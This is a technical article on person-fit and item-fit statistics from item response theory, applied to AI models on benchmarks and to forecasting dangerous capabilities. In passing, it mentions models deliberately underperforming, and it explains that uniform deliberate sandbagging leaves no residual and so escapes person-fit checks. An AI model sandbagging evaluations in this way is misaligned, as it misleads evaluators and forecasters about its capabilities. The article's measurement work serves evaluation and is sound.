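# Person-fit and item-fit diagnostics when AI models break a single-ability item model

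## What a single-ability item model assumes about AI models

Item response theory is a family of statistical models for test results. Educational testers developed it in the mid-twentieth century to estimate each candidate's ability and each question's difficulty from one table of right and wrong answers. AI researchers now apply it to AI models, mostly large language models, using questions from benchmarks, which are fixed collections of test problems with a scoring rule. The simplest version, a single-ability item model, gives each AI model one number for ability.

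An AI model sometimes fails questions that should be easy given its ability score, or solves ones that should be too hard. Specialists in test statistics call this misfit, and they measure it for one test-taker across many items (person fit) or for one item across many test-takers (item fit). How much misfit matters depends on how the score is used. It may matter little to someone choosing between two chatbots. It matters more to a forecaster who extends the ability trend to estimate when AI systems could run a serious cyberattack unaided, because it may mean that cyber skill is changing separately from the overall score.

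### Ability, difficulty and residuals

Sijtsma and Junker (2006), in *Item Response Theory*, trace the approach to Frederic Lord, who in 1952 drew the chance of a correct answer as a curve that rises with an unobserved ability. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the sparest version in 1960. The chance P that a test-taker solves an item is

P = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

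Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and the logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The chance of success depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty. An item's difficulty is the ability at which a test-taker has a 50% chance of solving it. A test-taker one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time, two units above 88%, and one unit below 27%.

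The units are logits, which measure log-odds. The odds of success are P/(1 − P), and in the Rasch model each extra logit of ability multiplies them by e, or about 2.7. When ability is two logits above an item's difficulty, the odds are roughly 7.4 to 1, which is equivalent to the 88% probability given earlier.

Real items differ in how sharply they separate the able from the less able, and the two-parameter model adds a number for this, the discrimination a:

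P = σ(a(θ − b)).

For a test-taker one unit above the difficulty, the chance is 88% if a = 2 and only 62% if a = 0.5. The extra parameter seems worth including for AI models. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted both versions to eight safety benchmarks. Discriminations varied about tenfold within each benchmark, and statistical tests rejected the Rasch model on all eight.

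The zero point and unit of the ability scale are conventions, so an ability of 2 has meaning only after someone chooses them. Briggs shows in *Assumptions and Properties of IRT Models* that one can shift every ability and difficulty by the same amount, or stretch them all by some factor and shrink the discriminations by the same factor, without changing any predicted probability.

A residual is the observed result minus the result the fitted model predicts. If the predicted probability of a correct answer is 0.88, a correct answer leaves a residual of +0.12 and a wrong one leaves −0.88. Infit and outfit, two standard fit statistics, are averages of squared residuals. Under the Rasch model, the best-fitting ability is the one at which the predicted number of correct answers equals the actual number. One test-taker's residuals therefore add up to zero, so misfit shows only in the pattern of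 positive and negative residuals across items.

Suppose a test has 100 questions, all of difficulty 0, half of them on cybersecurity. An AI model solves 44 of the 50 cybersecurity questions and 25 of the 50 others. Its total of 69 puts its ability at 0.8 logits. The fitted item model then predicts a score of 69% on each half, which is 19 percentage points too low on cybersecurity and 19 too high on the rest. On the cybersecurity questions alone, the AI model's ability would be 2 logits, so the single estimate understates its cybersecurity ability by 1.2 logits.

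### AI models as test-takers, benchmarks as items

Both formulas imply that all items rank the test-takers in the same order. A model with higher ability has a higher predicted chance of success on every item, whatever the item is about, as Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*. They give a counterexample from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Two 70-billion-parameter language models, OpenBuddy and Smaug, differed by seven correct answers out of 5,761, so any single-ability item model that ranks by total score would give them nearly equal ability estimates. Yet OpenBuddy did better at ordering adjectives, and Smaug did better at logical deduction with three objects.

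The mathematics is the same for AI models as for people, but the test-takers behave differently. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) notes that a language model set to choose its most probable next word will often give the same answer every time. A predicted 88% chance of success is therefore better read as the share of comparable questions that a model of this ability gets right than as a frequency over repeated tries. In other respects, language models are less steady than people. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) warns that their sensitivity to prompts and sampling settings makes it harder to assume a stable trait, so the "person" in the analysis is a model together with its test conditions.

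AI studies also have few test-takers, typically tens or hundreds of models answering thousands of questions, while a human exam may have many thousands of candidates. Takayama and Shimizu (2026) point out in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* that asking one model the same question many times reduces the noise in its answers but adds no new test-takers. Related models may not count as independent test-takers either. Small samples make item estimates unreliable. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their cohort of up to 192 models in half and used the first half to pick the 25 most discriminating items of one safety benchmark, AdvBench. In the second half, those items kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination. Statistical priors that pull extreme estimates towards ordinary values raised this to 68%. In a cohort of this size, an item may look strange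 only because of which models were included.

Forecasters often lack AI models' answers to individual questions because developers publish only averages, so they usually treat a whole benchmark as one item. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) model the score of an AI model on a benchmark as σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is a slope. This is the two-parameter formula applied to a percentage. They had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. With the formula, they could place all the models on one scale even though few had taken the same tests. To fix the scale, they set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, to zero and its slope to one. The Epoch Capabilities Index, published by the research organisation Epoch AI, grew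 out of this work and now adds Bayesian modelling, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

A benchmark only partly resembles a single question, because its slope has a different meaning. A question's slope measures how cleanly it separates test-takers, while a benchmark's slope mainly reflects how widely the difficulties of its questions spread. Suppose half of a benchmark's questions have difficulty −2 and half have difficulty +2. A model of ability 2 solves 98% of the easy half and 50% of the hard half, for a score of 74%. If all the questions had difficulty 0, the same model would score 88%. The mixed benchmark has a flatter curve even though the individual questions have the same slope in both cases.

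A residual also means something different for a benchmark than for a single question. The residual from one answer is mostly luck. On a benchmark of a thousand questions, the standard error from luck is at most about 1.6 percentage points, so a gap of ten points needs another explanation, though it may be as mundane as a different prompt or more computing time. A benchmark average also hides differences in performance within the benchmark. The imaginary model with 44 correct cyber answers and 25 others gets the same 69% as a model that is equally good at both. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that arbitrarily splitting one benchmark into two would roughly double its influence on the estimated abilities.

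### One ability and independent answers

A single-ability item model rests mainly on two assumptions, unidimensionality and local independence. Unidimensionality means that one ability, θ, accounts for everything the test-takers' results have in common. Local independence means that, once we know a test-taker's θ, its answer to one item gives no further information about its answer to another. Formally, the probability of a whole pattern of answers given θ is the product of the probabilities of the individual answers given θ. Sijtsma and Junker add monotonicity, which means that a higher ability never lowers the chance of success.

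The first two assumptions are closely linked. If a group of models has the same estimated ability and half of the group solves each of two cyber questions, local independence implies that a quarter should solve both. But suppose half the models are good at cybersecurity and solve each question 80% of the time, while the others solve each 20% of the time. Each question still has a 50% success rate, but the share of models solving both is the average of 64% and 4%, or 34%. The extra nine percentage points come from an ability that the fitted model left out. Psychometricians count dimensions by adding abilities until little or no dependence between items remains.

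Leftover dependence between items can also have simpler causes. Briggs lists questions that share a reading passage, build on earlier answers, or have a common format. A model may also tend to get two items about the same block of code both right or both wrong, even if no general skill links them.

Hardly anyone believes that one number literally describes an AI model. Ho and colleagues say it does not and adopt the assumption for simplicity. Still, the assumption may be close enough. One reason to expect this comes from *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026), which proposes that language models share a training objective, predicting internet text, and that this objective dominates their performance on all sorts of benchmarks. Its evidence comes from five subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, which is a narrow base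 for conclusions about agents that write and run code. The argument also weakens as developers put more of their effort into later training on particular skills.

Some evidence counts against the single-ability assumption. ARC is a set of visual grid puzzles that its creator designed to test abstract reasoning. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites an error analysis that attributed 80% of models' failures on ARC to misperceiving the picture. Pairing the same reasoning model with a stronger vision model improved the results. An ARC score therefore mixes at least two abilities, and a model that reasons very well but can't perceive the puzzles would get a mediocre score. A single number can summarize models even less well outside capability testing. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one factor explained 47% of the variation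 between models across their safety benchmarks, and three explained 77%.

Psychometricians have a weaker condition for tests with one dominant ability. It requires only that the dependence between items that remains after accounting for that ability, averaged over all pairs, shrinks towards zero as the test grows. This standard is sensible for ranking models but poor for finding a small, dangerous skill. In a pool of 5,000 questions, 20 questions on writing exploits make up only 190 of about 12.5 million pairs, so even strong dependence among them would barely change the average.

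### Why forecasters want a single axis

A single benchmark becomes less useful for comparing the top models as they improve. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when its top models score close to the ceiling and are statistically indistinguishable, and it found saturation in nearly half of the 60 benchmarks it examined. This happens because the logistic curve flattens as ability rises above an item's difficulty. One more logit of ability raises the success rate from 50% to 73% for a model that starts at the item's difficulty, but adds only about one percentage point for a model that starts four logits above it. A common scale avoids this problem by linking easy benchmarks to hard ones, so that the hard ones can measure models that have saturated the easy ones. Ho and colleagues found that ability at the frontier had risen by about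 0.55 units a year up to late 2025. Extending that trend in a straight line gives about 4.4 units in October 2028, compared with 2.65 for GPT-5. A forecaster who can say where on the scale a dangerous capability begins can use this line to estimate when models will reach it.

That last step assumes that the dangerous capability rises along with all the others. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) instead proposes a regression that predicts harmful uplift (the extra ability to do harm that a person gains from an AI system) from several benchmarks, each with its own weight. The reasoning is that different benchmarks may predict biological risk and cyber risk.

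Some AI systems are especially likely to fit the single-ability assumption poorly. Reasoning-trained models have had further training that rewards long chains of working, often on mathematics and code, and they may improve far more in those areas than in recalling facts. Developers tune narrow specialist models for one field, perhaps at the expense of others. An agent scaffold is the set of tools, prompts and control code that turns a language model into an agent, and a better scaffold can raise results on some tasks without any change to the language model. Ho and colleagues left specially scaffolded systems out of their data, partly because few of them have results on several benchmarks and partly because heavy tuning to one benchmark would give them an unrepresentative ability. This exclusion is reasonable for an index, but it removes some of the systems most likely to misfit.

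### What misfit can mean

Some misfit is noise. A test-taker with an 88% chance of success still fails about one time in eight, so a table with a hundred models and thousands of items will contain many such failures. Retesting a person would help show whether the misfit was noise. A model that repeats its answers word for word will repeat its unlucky ones too, so it is better to test it on new questions of the same kind.

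Misfit may also come from a faulty item. If the answer key is wrong, able models are marked wrong, weaker ones are sometimes marked right, and models of every type show large residuals on that question. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) searches for invalid questions by assuming that a single ability drives all the answers. Items should then correlate positively with one another, and an item whose statistics fall outside the expected range is suspect. But if that assumption is false, a sound question about a rare skill can produce the same unusual statistics as a broken one. Truong and Koyejo describe a long-running dispute between followers of Rasch, who would discard misfitting items because they measure something else, and other psychometricians, who would keep them and enlarge the model. For forecasting dangerous capabilities, routinely discarding these items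 seems riskier than keeping them, because it may remove the few questions that test the dangerous skill.

The test-taker may instead be unusual in a way that has little to do with capability. In human testing, improbable answer patterns can point to cheating or carelessness. A language model may have met the questions during training, or may be underperforming on purpose. It may also just have a habit, such as favoring one answer letter. Luo and colleagues compared two variants of the Mistral 7B model that differed by only four correct answers on 250 questions about humorous misspellings of names. One was about 30 percentage points better when the correct option was A, and the other about 35 points better when it was C. The residuals are large and systematic, but they need not concern forecasters.

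The remaining possibility is a missing dimension, meaning an ability that varies between models independently enough to need its own number. In that case, residuals follow the same pattern across a whole class of items and across several models, and the pattern recurs on new items of that class. Of the possible explanations, this is the one that would make forecasts along a single axis persistently wrong. Whether a pattern reflects a missing dimension or just an odd test-taker depends partly on how many models show it. One cyber specialist among two hundred general models is an outlier that hardly affects the fitted scale, but if twenty developers train cyber specialists, the same pattern of answers becomes a dimension. Because the cohort consists of whichever models researchers happened to test, a good fit to past models cannot rule out an ability that no developer had yet trained separately.

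## Infit, outfit and the likelihood index for one model or one item

A benchmark of 5,000 questions leaves 5,000 residuals for each AI model. Testers usually condense residuals into a single number for each test-taker or item, commonly outfit, infit or the likelihood index lz. All three combine the same residuals and differ mainly in how much weight they give an unexpected answer when the item is very easy or very hard for the test-taker.

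### From residuals to mean squares

Raw residuals are awkward to average because some items leave more room for luck than others. An item with an even chance of success always leaves a residual of +0.5 or −0.5, however good the item model. An item with a 95% chance of success usually leaves +0.05 and occasionally −0.95. Dividing each residual by its standard deviation makes them comparable. A right-or-wrong answer has variance P(1 − P), so the standardised residual is

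z = (x − P) / √(P(1 − P)),

where x is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the item model is right, z² averages exactly 1. A correct answer has probability P and gives z² = (1 − P)/P, a wrong one has probability 1 − P and gives z² = P/(1 − P), and the two products, 1 − P and P, add up to 1.

In the Rasch model P/(1 − P) equals e^(θ − b), so z² for a given outcome depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty. Failing an item one logit below one's ability gives z² = 2.7, and failing one three logits below gives 20. Solving the easier item, as nearly everyone of that ability would, gives 0.05.

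Outfit is the plain average of z² over n answers. Infit divides the total squared residual by the total variance:

outfit = Σz² / n

infit = Σ(x − P)² / ΣP(1 − P)

For person fit, the sums run over the items that one test-taker answered. For item fit, they run over the test-takers who answered one item. Infit is also an average of z², but with weights P(1 − P). The weight is 0.25 when the chance of success is even and 0.045 when the gap is three logits, so infit mostly reflects items near the test-taker's ability. The names are short for "inlier-sensitive" and "outlier-sensitive" fit, as Linacre (2002) explains in *What do Infit and Outfit, Mean-square and Standardized mean?*

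*An NCME Instructional Module on Item-Fit Statistics for Item Response Theory Models* (Ames and Penfield, 2015) works through an example with one item of difficulty 0 and 20 test-takers with abilities from −3.8 to 3.8. The item's outfit is 0.66 and its infit is 0.89. One test-taker, who failed the item despite an 86% chance of success, accounts for 6.05 of the 13.11 points in the outfit sum. When there are few test-takers, one careless slip can dominate outfit in this way.

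Values above 1 mean that the answers are more random than the item model predicts (underfit), and values below 1 mean that they are less random (overfit). An outfit of 1.2 indicates 20% more randomness than predicted, and 0.7 indicates 30% less (Wright and Linacre, 1994, *Reasonable mean-square fit values*).

In human testing, high outfit tends to come from lucky guesses and careless mistakes, which are easy to diagnose. Linacre associates high infit with "alternative curricula", meaning groups who learned different material, and considers it the greater threat to measurement. AI developers who train on different data and tasks are in effect teaching different curricula, so high infit is probably a better hint of a second dimension than high outfit. However, a wrong answer key can also raise an item's infit.

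Overfit is easy to overlook because it resembles good behaviour. In the extreme case, a test-taker solves everything up to some difficulty and fails everything beyond it, whereas the Rasch model predicts a mix of successes and failures near that point. *Person Fit Statistics* mentions that overfit can arise when the scorer marks unreached items as wrong. The same could happen with an AI agent that runs out of budget, if the tasks go from easy to hard and the evaluator marks the unreached ones as failures.

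### The likelihood index

The likelihood index starts from the probability of the whole answer pattern. Drasgow, Levine and Williams (1984) introduced it in *Appropriateness Measurement with Polychotomous Item Response Models and Standardized Indices*, which appeared as a journal article the following year. They wanted to find candidates whose multiple-choice scores misrepresented their ability, for instance because they had copied answers or entered a block of answers one row too high on the answer sheet. The log-likelihood of a pattern is

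l = Σ [x log P + (1 − x) log(1 − P)].

A very negative l means an improbable pattern, but what counts as very negative depends on the candidate's ability. On the 85 verbal items of a 1975 SAT, a US college admissions test, the average l was about −36 for the weakest candidates and about −42 for those one unit below the middle of the scale. A fixed threshold on l would have treated the second group as more suspicious for no good reason. Drasgow and colleagues therefore subtracted the mean that the item model predicts at the estimated ability and divided by the predicted standard deviation:

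E(l) = Σ [P log P + (1 − P) log(1 − P)]

Var(l) = Σ P(1 − P) [log(P/(1 − P))]²

lz = (l − E(l)) / √Var(l)

An lz of 0 is meant to be typical. Strongly negative values indicate an improbable response pattern, and positive values indicate one that is more probable than usual.

The numerator of lz is a weighted sum of residuals, Σ(x − P)w, with w = log(P/(1 − P)). Sinharay (2026) notes in *Simplicity Above Elegance* that infit and outfit belong to the same family. Some algebra gives weights proportional to 1 − 2P for infit and to (1 − 2P)/(P(1 − P)) for outfit. An item three logits from the test-taker's ability weighs three times as much in lz as an item one logit away, about twice as much in infit, and eight and a half times as much in outfit.

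### Six items, one score, three patterns

Suppose an AI model solves three of six items that follow the Rasch model and have difficulties −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3. At θ = 0 the predicted number of correct answers is exactly 3, so 0 is the best-fitting ability whichever three items it solves. Each item then contributes as follows.

| Difficulty b | P | P(1 − P) | z² if solved | z² if failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
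| −3 | 0.953 | 0.045 | 0.05 | 20.09 |
| −2 | 0.881 | 0.105 | 0.14 | 7.39 |
| −1 | 0.731 | 0.197 | 0.37 | 2.72 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.197 | 2.72 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.105 | 7.39 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.045 | 20.09 | 0.05 |

If the AI model solves the three easiest items, the z² values add up to 1.11, and dividing by six gives an outfit of 0.18. The squared residuals add up to 0.178 and the variances to 0.694, so the infit, their ratio, is 0.26. The log-likelihood is −0.98, against a predicted mean of −2.28 and a standard deviation of 1.43, so lz is 0.91.

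If the model fails the item at −1 and solves the one at 1, two values in the outfit sum each rise from 0.37 to 2.72, and the log-likelihood drops by 2. If it instead fails the easiest item and solves the hardest, two values each rise from 0.05 to 20.09, and the log-likelihood drops by 6.

| Pattern | Outfit | Infit | lz | Share of three-item scorers who show it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the three easiest | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.91 | 76% |
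| Fails b = −1, solves b = 1 | 0.97 | 1.59 | −0.49 | 10% |
| Fails b = −3, solves b = 3 | 6.86 | 2.87 | −3.29 | 0.2% |

The last column applies to test-takers who follow the Rasch model exactly. Given the total score, the probability of a response pattern does not depend on ability, so one can list all 20 ways of solving three of the six items and compute the probability of each.

In the second row, outfit is very close to 1 while infit is well above it. The two unexpected responses in that row are only mildly surprising, and they are on items with difficulties close to the test-taker's ability, which infit weights most heavily. In the third row both statistics are high, but outfit is much higher. The first row shows overfit by any customary standard, but so would three quarters of test-takers who fit the model and have this score, so a low value is uninformative on a test this short.

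To check whether misfit matters, Linacre recommends deleting the suspect answers and estimating the ability again. Deleting the two surprising answers in the third row leaves two successes on four items, at −2, −1, 1 and 2, and the estimated ability is still 0. The misfit therefore makes no difference to that estimate, but it could matter a great deal to someone interested in the skill that the hardest item tests.

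### Where the cut-offs come from

The most cited limits for infit and outfit come from Wright and Linacre, who proposed them for items. As rules of thumb, they suggest 0.8 to 1.2 for high-stakes multiple-choice tests, 0.7 to 1.3 for other multiple-choice tests, 0.6 to 1.4 for rating-scale surveys, and 0.5 to 1.7 for clinical observation. Linacre later gave a simpler scheme in which values from 0.5 to 1.5 are useful for measurement and values above 2 damage it. In *Rasch Power Analysis* (2003), he bases this scheme on informal simulations and experience with hundreds of data sets.

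The cut-offs for lz come from the normal distribution, which Drasgow and colleagues chose as the common scale. A value below −1.64 should occur by chance 5% of the time, and a value below −2.33 should occur 1% of the time. Many analysts use −2 instead.

Critics object that no fixed limit can suit every test. Müller (2020), in *Item fit statistics for Rasch analysis*, simulated data that fit the Rasch model and examined the resulting infit and outfit values. The range from 0.5 to 1.5 was right only for samples of up to about 150 people and tests of up to about ten items, while 0.7 to 1.3 suited samples of about 200. An older rule makes the limits depend on the number of test-takers, n, with 1 ± 2/√n for infit and 1 ± 6/√n for outfit. For 100 test-takers, this gives 0.8 to 1.2 for infit and 0.4 to 1.6 for outfit. The infit rule worked fairly well in her simulations, provided she computed the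 residuals without using individual ability estimates.

The usual residuals are too small because the estimation procedure fits each person's ability to that person's answers. With ten items, outfit averaged 0.91 and infit 0.94 even though the data fitted the model, and with 20 items they averaged 0.96 and 0.97. Even this small bias matters in large samples, because formal tests detect it. With 2,000 people and ten items, between 44% and 84% of infit tests at the 5% level rejected items that fitted the model. Müller therefore predicts each answer from the person's total score instead of the estimated ability.

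The normal table for lz is also unreliable, most obviously on short tests. It puts the probability of a value of −3.29 or lower at about 1 in 2,000. In the six-item example, a test-taker who follows the Rasch model and solves three items gets a value that low about once in 160 tries, roughly twelve times as often as the table predicts. The distribution has a long negative tail because a short pattern has much more room to be odd than to be ordinary. *Efficient Corrections for Standardized Person-Fit Statistics* (Gorney, Sinharay and Eckerly, 2024) shows the same skew on a 12-item test. This skew produces too many false alarms when thresholds are strict.

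### Corrected lz and simulated cut-offs

Estimating ability also distorts lz, and this problem persists on long tests. Because the ability estimate adapts to the answers, lz varies less than the normal table assumes, and real misfit can look unremarkable. Tom Snijders published a correction in 2001, and analysts call the corrected index lz*. Sinharay gives a simpler derivation, in which the variance of l shrinks by

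(ΣP′w)² / I.

Here P′ is the slope of an item's curve at the estimated ability, w is the lz weight from before, and I is the information, ΣP′²/(P(1 − P)), which measures how precisely the test estimates ability.

In the Rasch model, let d be the gap θ − b on each item. The uncorrected variance, ΣP(1 − P)d², measures the spread of the gaps around zero, while the corrected variance measures their spread around their weighted average. In the six-item example the gaps average zero, so the correction changes nothing. The correction is large when most items are easy for the test-taker, as they usually are for a strong AI model on an older benchmark.

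A benchmark has 50 items of difficulty −1 and 50 of difficulty −3. An AI model solves 40 of the first group and 44 of the second, and its total of 84 gives an estimated ability of almost exactly 0. The Rasch model predicts about 36 and 48 correct answers, so this AI model has failed six very easy items when two or three failures would be normal. Uncorrected lz is −1.3, and the probability of a value at least that low under a normal distribution is about 1 in 10. Corrected lz is −2.6, which lowers the probability to about 1 in 240. The exact probability of six or more such failures, found by counting all the patterns with the same total, is about 1 in 60. The probability from uncorrected lz is therefore too high to flag an unusual result, while the one from corrected lz is too low because the correction adjusts for the variance but not the skew.

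The remaining error is modest on most tests. Sinharay simulated test-takers who fitted the item model and applied lz* at the 1% level. It wrongly flagged 1.7% of them on 12-item tests, 1.5% on 36-item tests and 1.3% on 72-item tests. He also found that textbooks and software had copied an unnecessary adjustment to the mean from Snijders's paper, and that this adjustment can add false alarms on short tests. Gorney and colleagues offer formulas that correct for the skew and the estimated ability together.

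A more general remedy is to simulate the null distribution, the values a statistic takes when the data fit the model. The analyst fits the item model to the real data, generates many artificial data sets from the fitted abilities and difficulties, then refits the model and recomputes the statistic for each one. The range of simulated values replaces the fixed cut-off. Linacre (1997), in *Lz*, found that answer strings simulated to fit a rating-scale model had lz values of 0.5 to 1.1 when they should have centred on 0, and he quotes advice to simulate the null distribution for lz. He concluded that lz was markedly less useful than infit and outfit, contradicting a study from the same year that had recommended it for general use on right-or-wrong items. He used rating scales and only a few strings, so his results do not settle whether lz is less useful for benchmarks.

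*Detecting item misfit in Rasch models* (Johansson, 2025) tested simulated cut-offs on a problem close to the forecaster's. One item out of 20 drew on a second ability that was nearly unrelated to the first. With 250 test-takers, infit detected the item in 97% of runs when its difficulty matched the average ability, but in only 71% when it was two logits away. Outfit did worse throughout. Even with simulated cut-offs, sound items began to fail the check in samples of 1,000 or more.

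He also found that misfitting items distort the fit statistics of sound ones. With three misfitting items in the test, a related statistic classed one sound item as overfitting in 21% of runs. The Rasch model gives all items the same slope, so when noisy items flatten that slope, ordinary items look too steep. Johansson therefore advises removing underfitting items one at a time and refitting after each removal. This is reasonable for cleaning up a questionnaire, but on a general benchmark it could remove a second dimension item by item, with fit improving at every step.

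### How discrimination absorbs misfit

Under the Rasch model, an item can misfit just because its curve is steeper or flatter than the others. Suppose equal numbers of AI models lie one and two logits above and below an item's difficulty. If the item's true discrimination is 2 and the analyst assumes 1, the expected infit is 0.51 and the expected outfit is 0.46. If the true discrimination is 0.5, the expected infit is 1.54 and the expected outfit is 1.67. *The effect of interactions between item discrimination and item difficulty* likewise found in simulations that infit and outfit are a fairly consistent index of discrimination.

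This leads to some odd results. *My Best Items Don't Fit!* opens with a letter from a test constructor whose three most discriminating items, out of 13, failed the Rasch fit test by a huge margin. Under the two-parameter model, high discrimination no longer makes an item a misfit. Discrimination varies tenfold in the safety benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues studied, so misfit in a Rasch analysis of them would mostly reflect those differences.

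But the extra parameter can also absorb a second ability. For example, on an item about exploiting software, half the AI models at every level of general ability might have a special skill that adds two logits, while the other half have a deficit that subtracts two. AI models whose general ability is one logit above the item's difficulty would then have an average success rate of 61%, and those two logits above it would average 74%. An ordinary item with a discrimination of 0.5 would give 62% and 73%. The two-parameter model will fit this item almost perfectly with a single ability, so the item's infit and outfit will be close to 1.

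The low discrimination then reduces the item's influence on the ability estimate. In the two-parameter model, each residual in the equation for ability is weighted by the item's discrimination, a, so an item with a = 0.5 counts a quarter as much as one with a = 2. The fitted ability becomes less sensitive to the hacking skill, and a forecaster who reads a = 0.5 as "a noisy question" would misunderstand the item. The data still contain evidence of a second skill in the way residuals on several such items rise and fall together across models, which the residual correlation Q3 measures.

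Infit and outfit are also harder to interpret outside the Rasch model. The documentation of irtQ, a software package for fitting item models, cautions that their expected distributions are less well understood there. It includes a demonstration with 1,000 simulated test-takers and 20 items, in which the software fitted the same kind of item model that had generated the data. Infit ranged from 0.78 to 0.99 and outfit from 0.52 to 1.06, so an analyst using the strict limits of 0.8 to 1.2 would have rejected several sound items.

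### Few AI models and thousands of items

The length of AI benchmarks mostly helps person-fit analysis. The bias that Müller found with ten items nearly disappears with thousands of items, and so does the skew in lz.

On a long benchmark, though, almost any departure from the item model becomes statistically significant. If the earlier benchmark grew from 100 items to 5,000 and the AI model's success rates stayed the same, infit would stay at 1.13 and outfit at 1.63, because they measure the size of the misfit, but corrected lz would go from −2.6 to about −19. Wright and Linacre quote a warning by the statistician Per Martin-Löf that ordinary significance tests are too destructive for large data sets, since no item model is exactly true. Linacre suggests checking instead whether the mean square is convincingly above some tolerable level, such as 1.5. On long benchmarks, the infit value or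 the change in estimated ability is more informative than an extreme lz.

Person fit also depends on item difficulties, which are estimated from only a few AI models. With 100 models, spread as in the discrimination example, the standard error of one difficulty is about 0.26 logits. These errors largely average out over thousands of items if they are independent, but not if they are all in the same direction for one class of items, for instance because nearly every AI model in the cohort lacked the relevant skill.

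An unusual AI model may distort the estimated item difficulties. If only three AI models solve a hard item and one is a cyber specialist, the specialist's success makes the item look easier, which makes that success look less surprising. *Reducing Calibration Bias for Person Fit Assessment by Mixture Model Expansion* (2025) addresses this by adding a separate class to the item model for test-takers with the suspected pattern. Drasgow and colleagues had less reason to worry, because they estimated their items from 3,000 answer sheets and earlier work had detected aberrant candidates well even when some were in the estimation sample. In a small cohort, it seems sensible to leave the AI model under examination out when estimating the difficulties.

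The problem is worse for item fit. With the spread of AI models just described, the infit of a sound item has a standard deviation of about 1.5/√n, where n is the number of AI models. For 100 AI models this is 0.15, so about 5% of sound items will fall outside 0.7 to 1.3. On a benchmark of 5,000 items, that is roughly 230 false alarms, and with 40 AI models there would be more than 1,000. Many AI models are also closely related, so the effective n is smaller and the true scatter is wider. A list of the worst-fitting items is still useful for deciding which questions a person should read first, but it cannot show by itself that those questions are faulty.

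The items that matter most to a forecaster are the hardest to check. Tests of dangerous capabilities are meant to be difficult, so their items are far above the ability of most AI models in the cohort. Johansson's detection rate fell in that range even with 250 test-takers.

Rasch analysts usually hold items to stricter fit standards than people. A note appended to *Reasonable mean-square fit values* explains that a few misfitting people barely affect a large data set, while a few misfitting items may reveal a wrong answer key or a badly defined test. In forecasting, test-takers may need the stricter standard, because a misfitting test-taker could be the newest frontier model, and forecasters extend the trend at the frontier.

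### Changes that leave no residual

Suppose a new training method raises an AI model's log-odds of success by 1.5 on every item. Under the Rasch model, each probability changes from σ(θ − b) to σ(θ + 1.5 − b), which is the same as raising θ by 1.5. The estimated ability goes up, and the answers fit the Rasch model exactly as well as before. Likewise, an AI model that deliberately lowers its log-odds by the same amount on every item will look like an honest, weaker one. In the two-parameter model, a change has this effect when it shifts each item's log-odds in proportion to the item's discrimination.

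Person fit responds only to differences between items. Infit, outfit and lz respond only to some of these differences, because they weight each residual by the item's predicted chance of success and ignore the item's content. An AI model can be much better at one skill than another and still get an infit and outfit of exactly 1 if all the items for both skills are equally hard.

When an analyst already suspects a particular class of items, a more direct test is better. Sinharay says that general-purpose person-fit statistics suit cases with no specific suspicion, and that a likelihood-ratio test of whether ability is the same on two sets of items can be more powerful. A forecaster might compare cyber items with all the others. The test estimates ability on each set, so it shows the direction and size of the difference in logits, which a high infit does not.

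## Residual correlations, extra factors and posterior predictive checks

If an analyst has no suspected class of items to compare with the rest, they can still check the residuals on pairs of items. If the fitted item model left out an ability, the residuals on the items that use it will be correlated across AI models.

### Q3 on a small table of residuals

The psychometrician Wendy Yen proposed the usual measure, Q3, in 1984. It is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between two items' residuals across test-takers:

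Q3 = Σ(dᵢ − mᵢ)(dⱼ − mⱼ) / √[Σ(dᵢ − mᵢ)² · Σ(dⱼ − mⱼ)²]

Here dᵢ is one test-taker's residual on item i, mᵢ is the average residual on that item, and the sums run over test-takers.

Suppose eight AI models answer four items of equal difficulty, two on software exploits and two on algebra, and each model solves exactly two. The Rasch model then predicts a 50% chance of success for every AI model on every item, so every residual is +0.5 or −0.5.

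| AI model | Exploit 1 | Exploit 2 | Algebra 1 | Algebra 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| D | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| E | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| F | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| G | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| H | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |

The residuals on the two exploit items have the same sign for four AI models and opposite signs for the other four, so Q3 is 0. The algebra pair also has a Q3 of 0. The residuals on an exploit item and an algebra item have the same sign for two of the eight models, so Q3 is (2 − 6)/8 = −0.5.

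A Q3 of 0 indicates dependence here, even though it looks like independence. Each AI model's residuals add up to zero, so an unexpected success on one item has to be offset on the others, which pushes the correlations below zero. If n items have equally variable residuals, their correlations must average −1/(n − 1). For four items that is −0.33, which is also the average of the six correlations in the example. The exploit pair's correlation is 0.33 above this baseline. The manual for the Rasch program Winsteps, in *Table 23.99 Largest residual correlations for items*, mentions Yen's remedy of adding 1/(n − 1) to each correlation.

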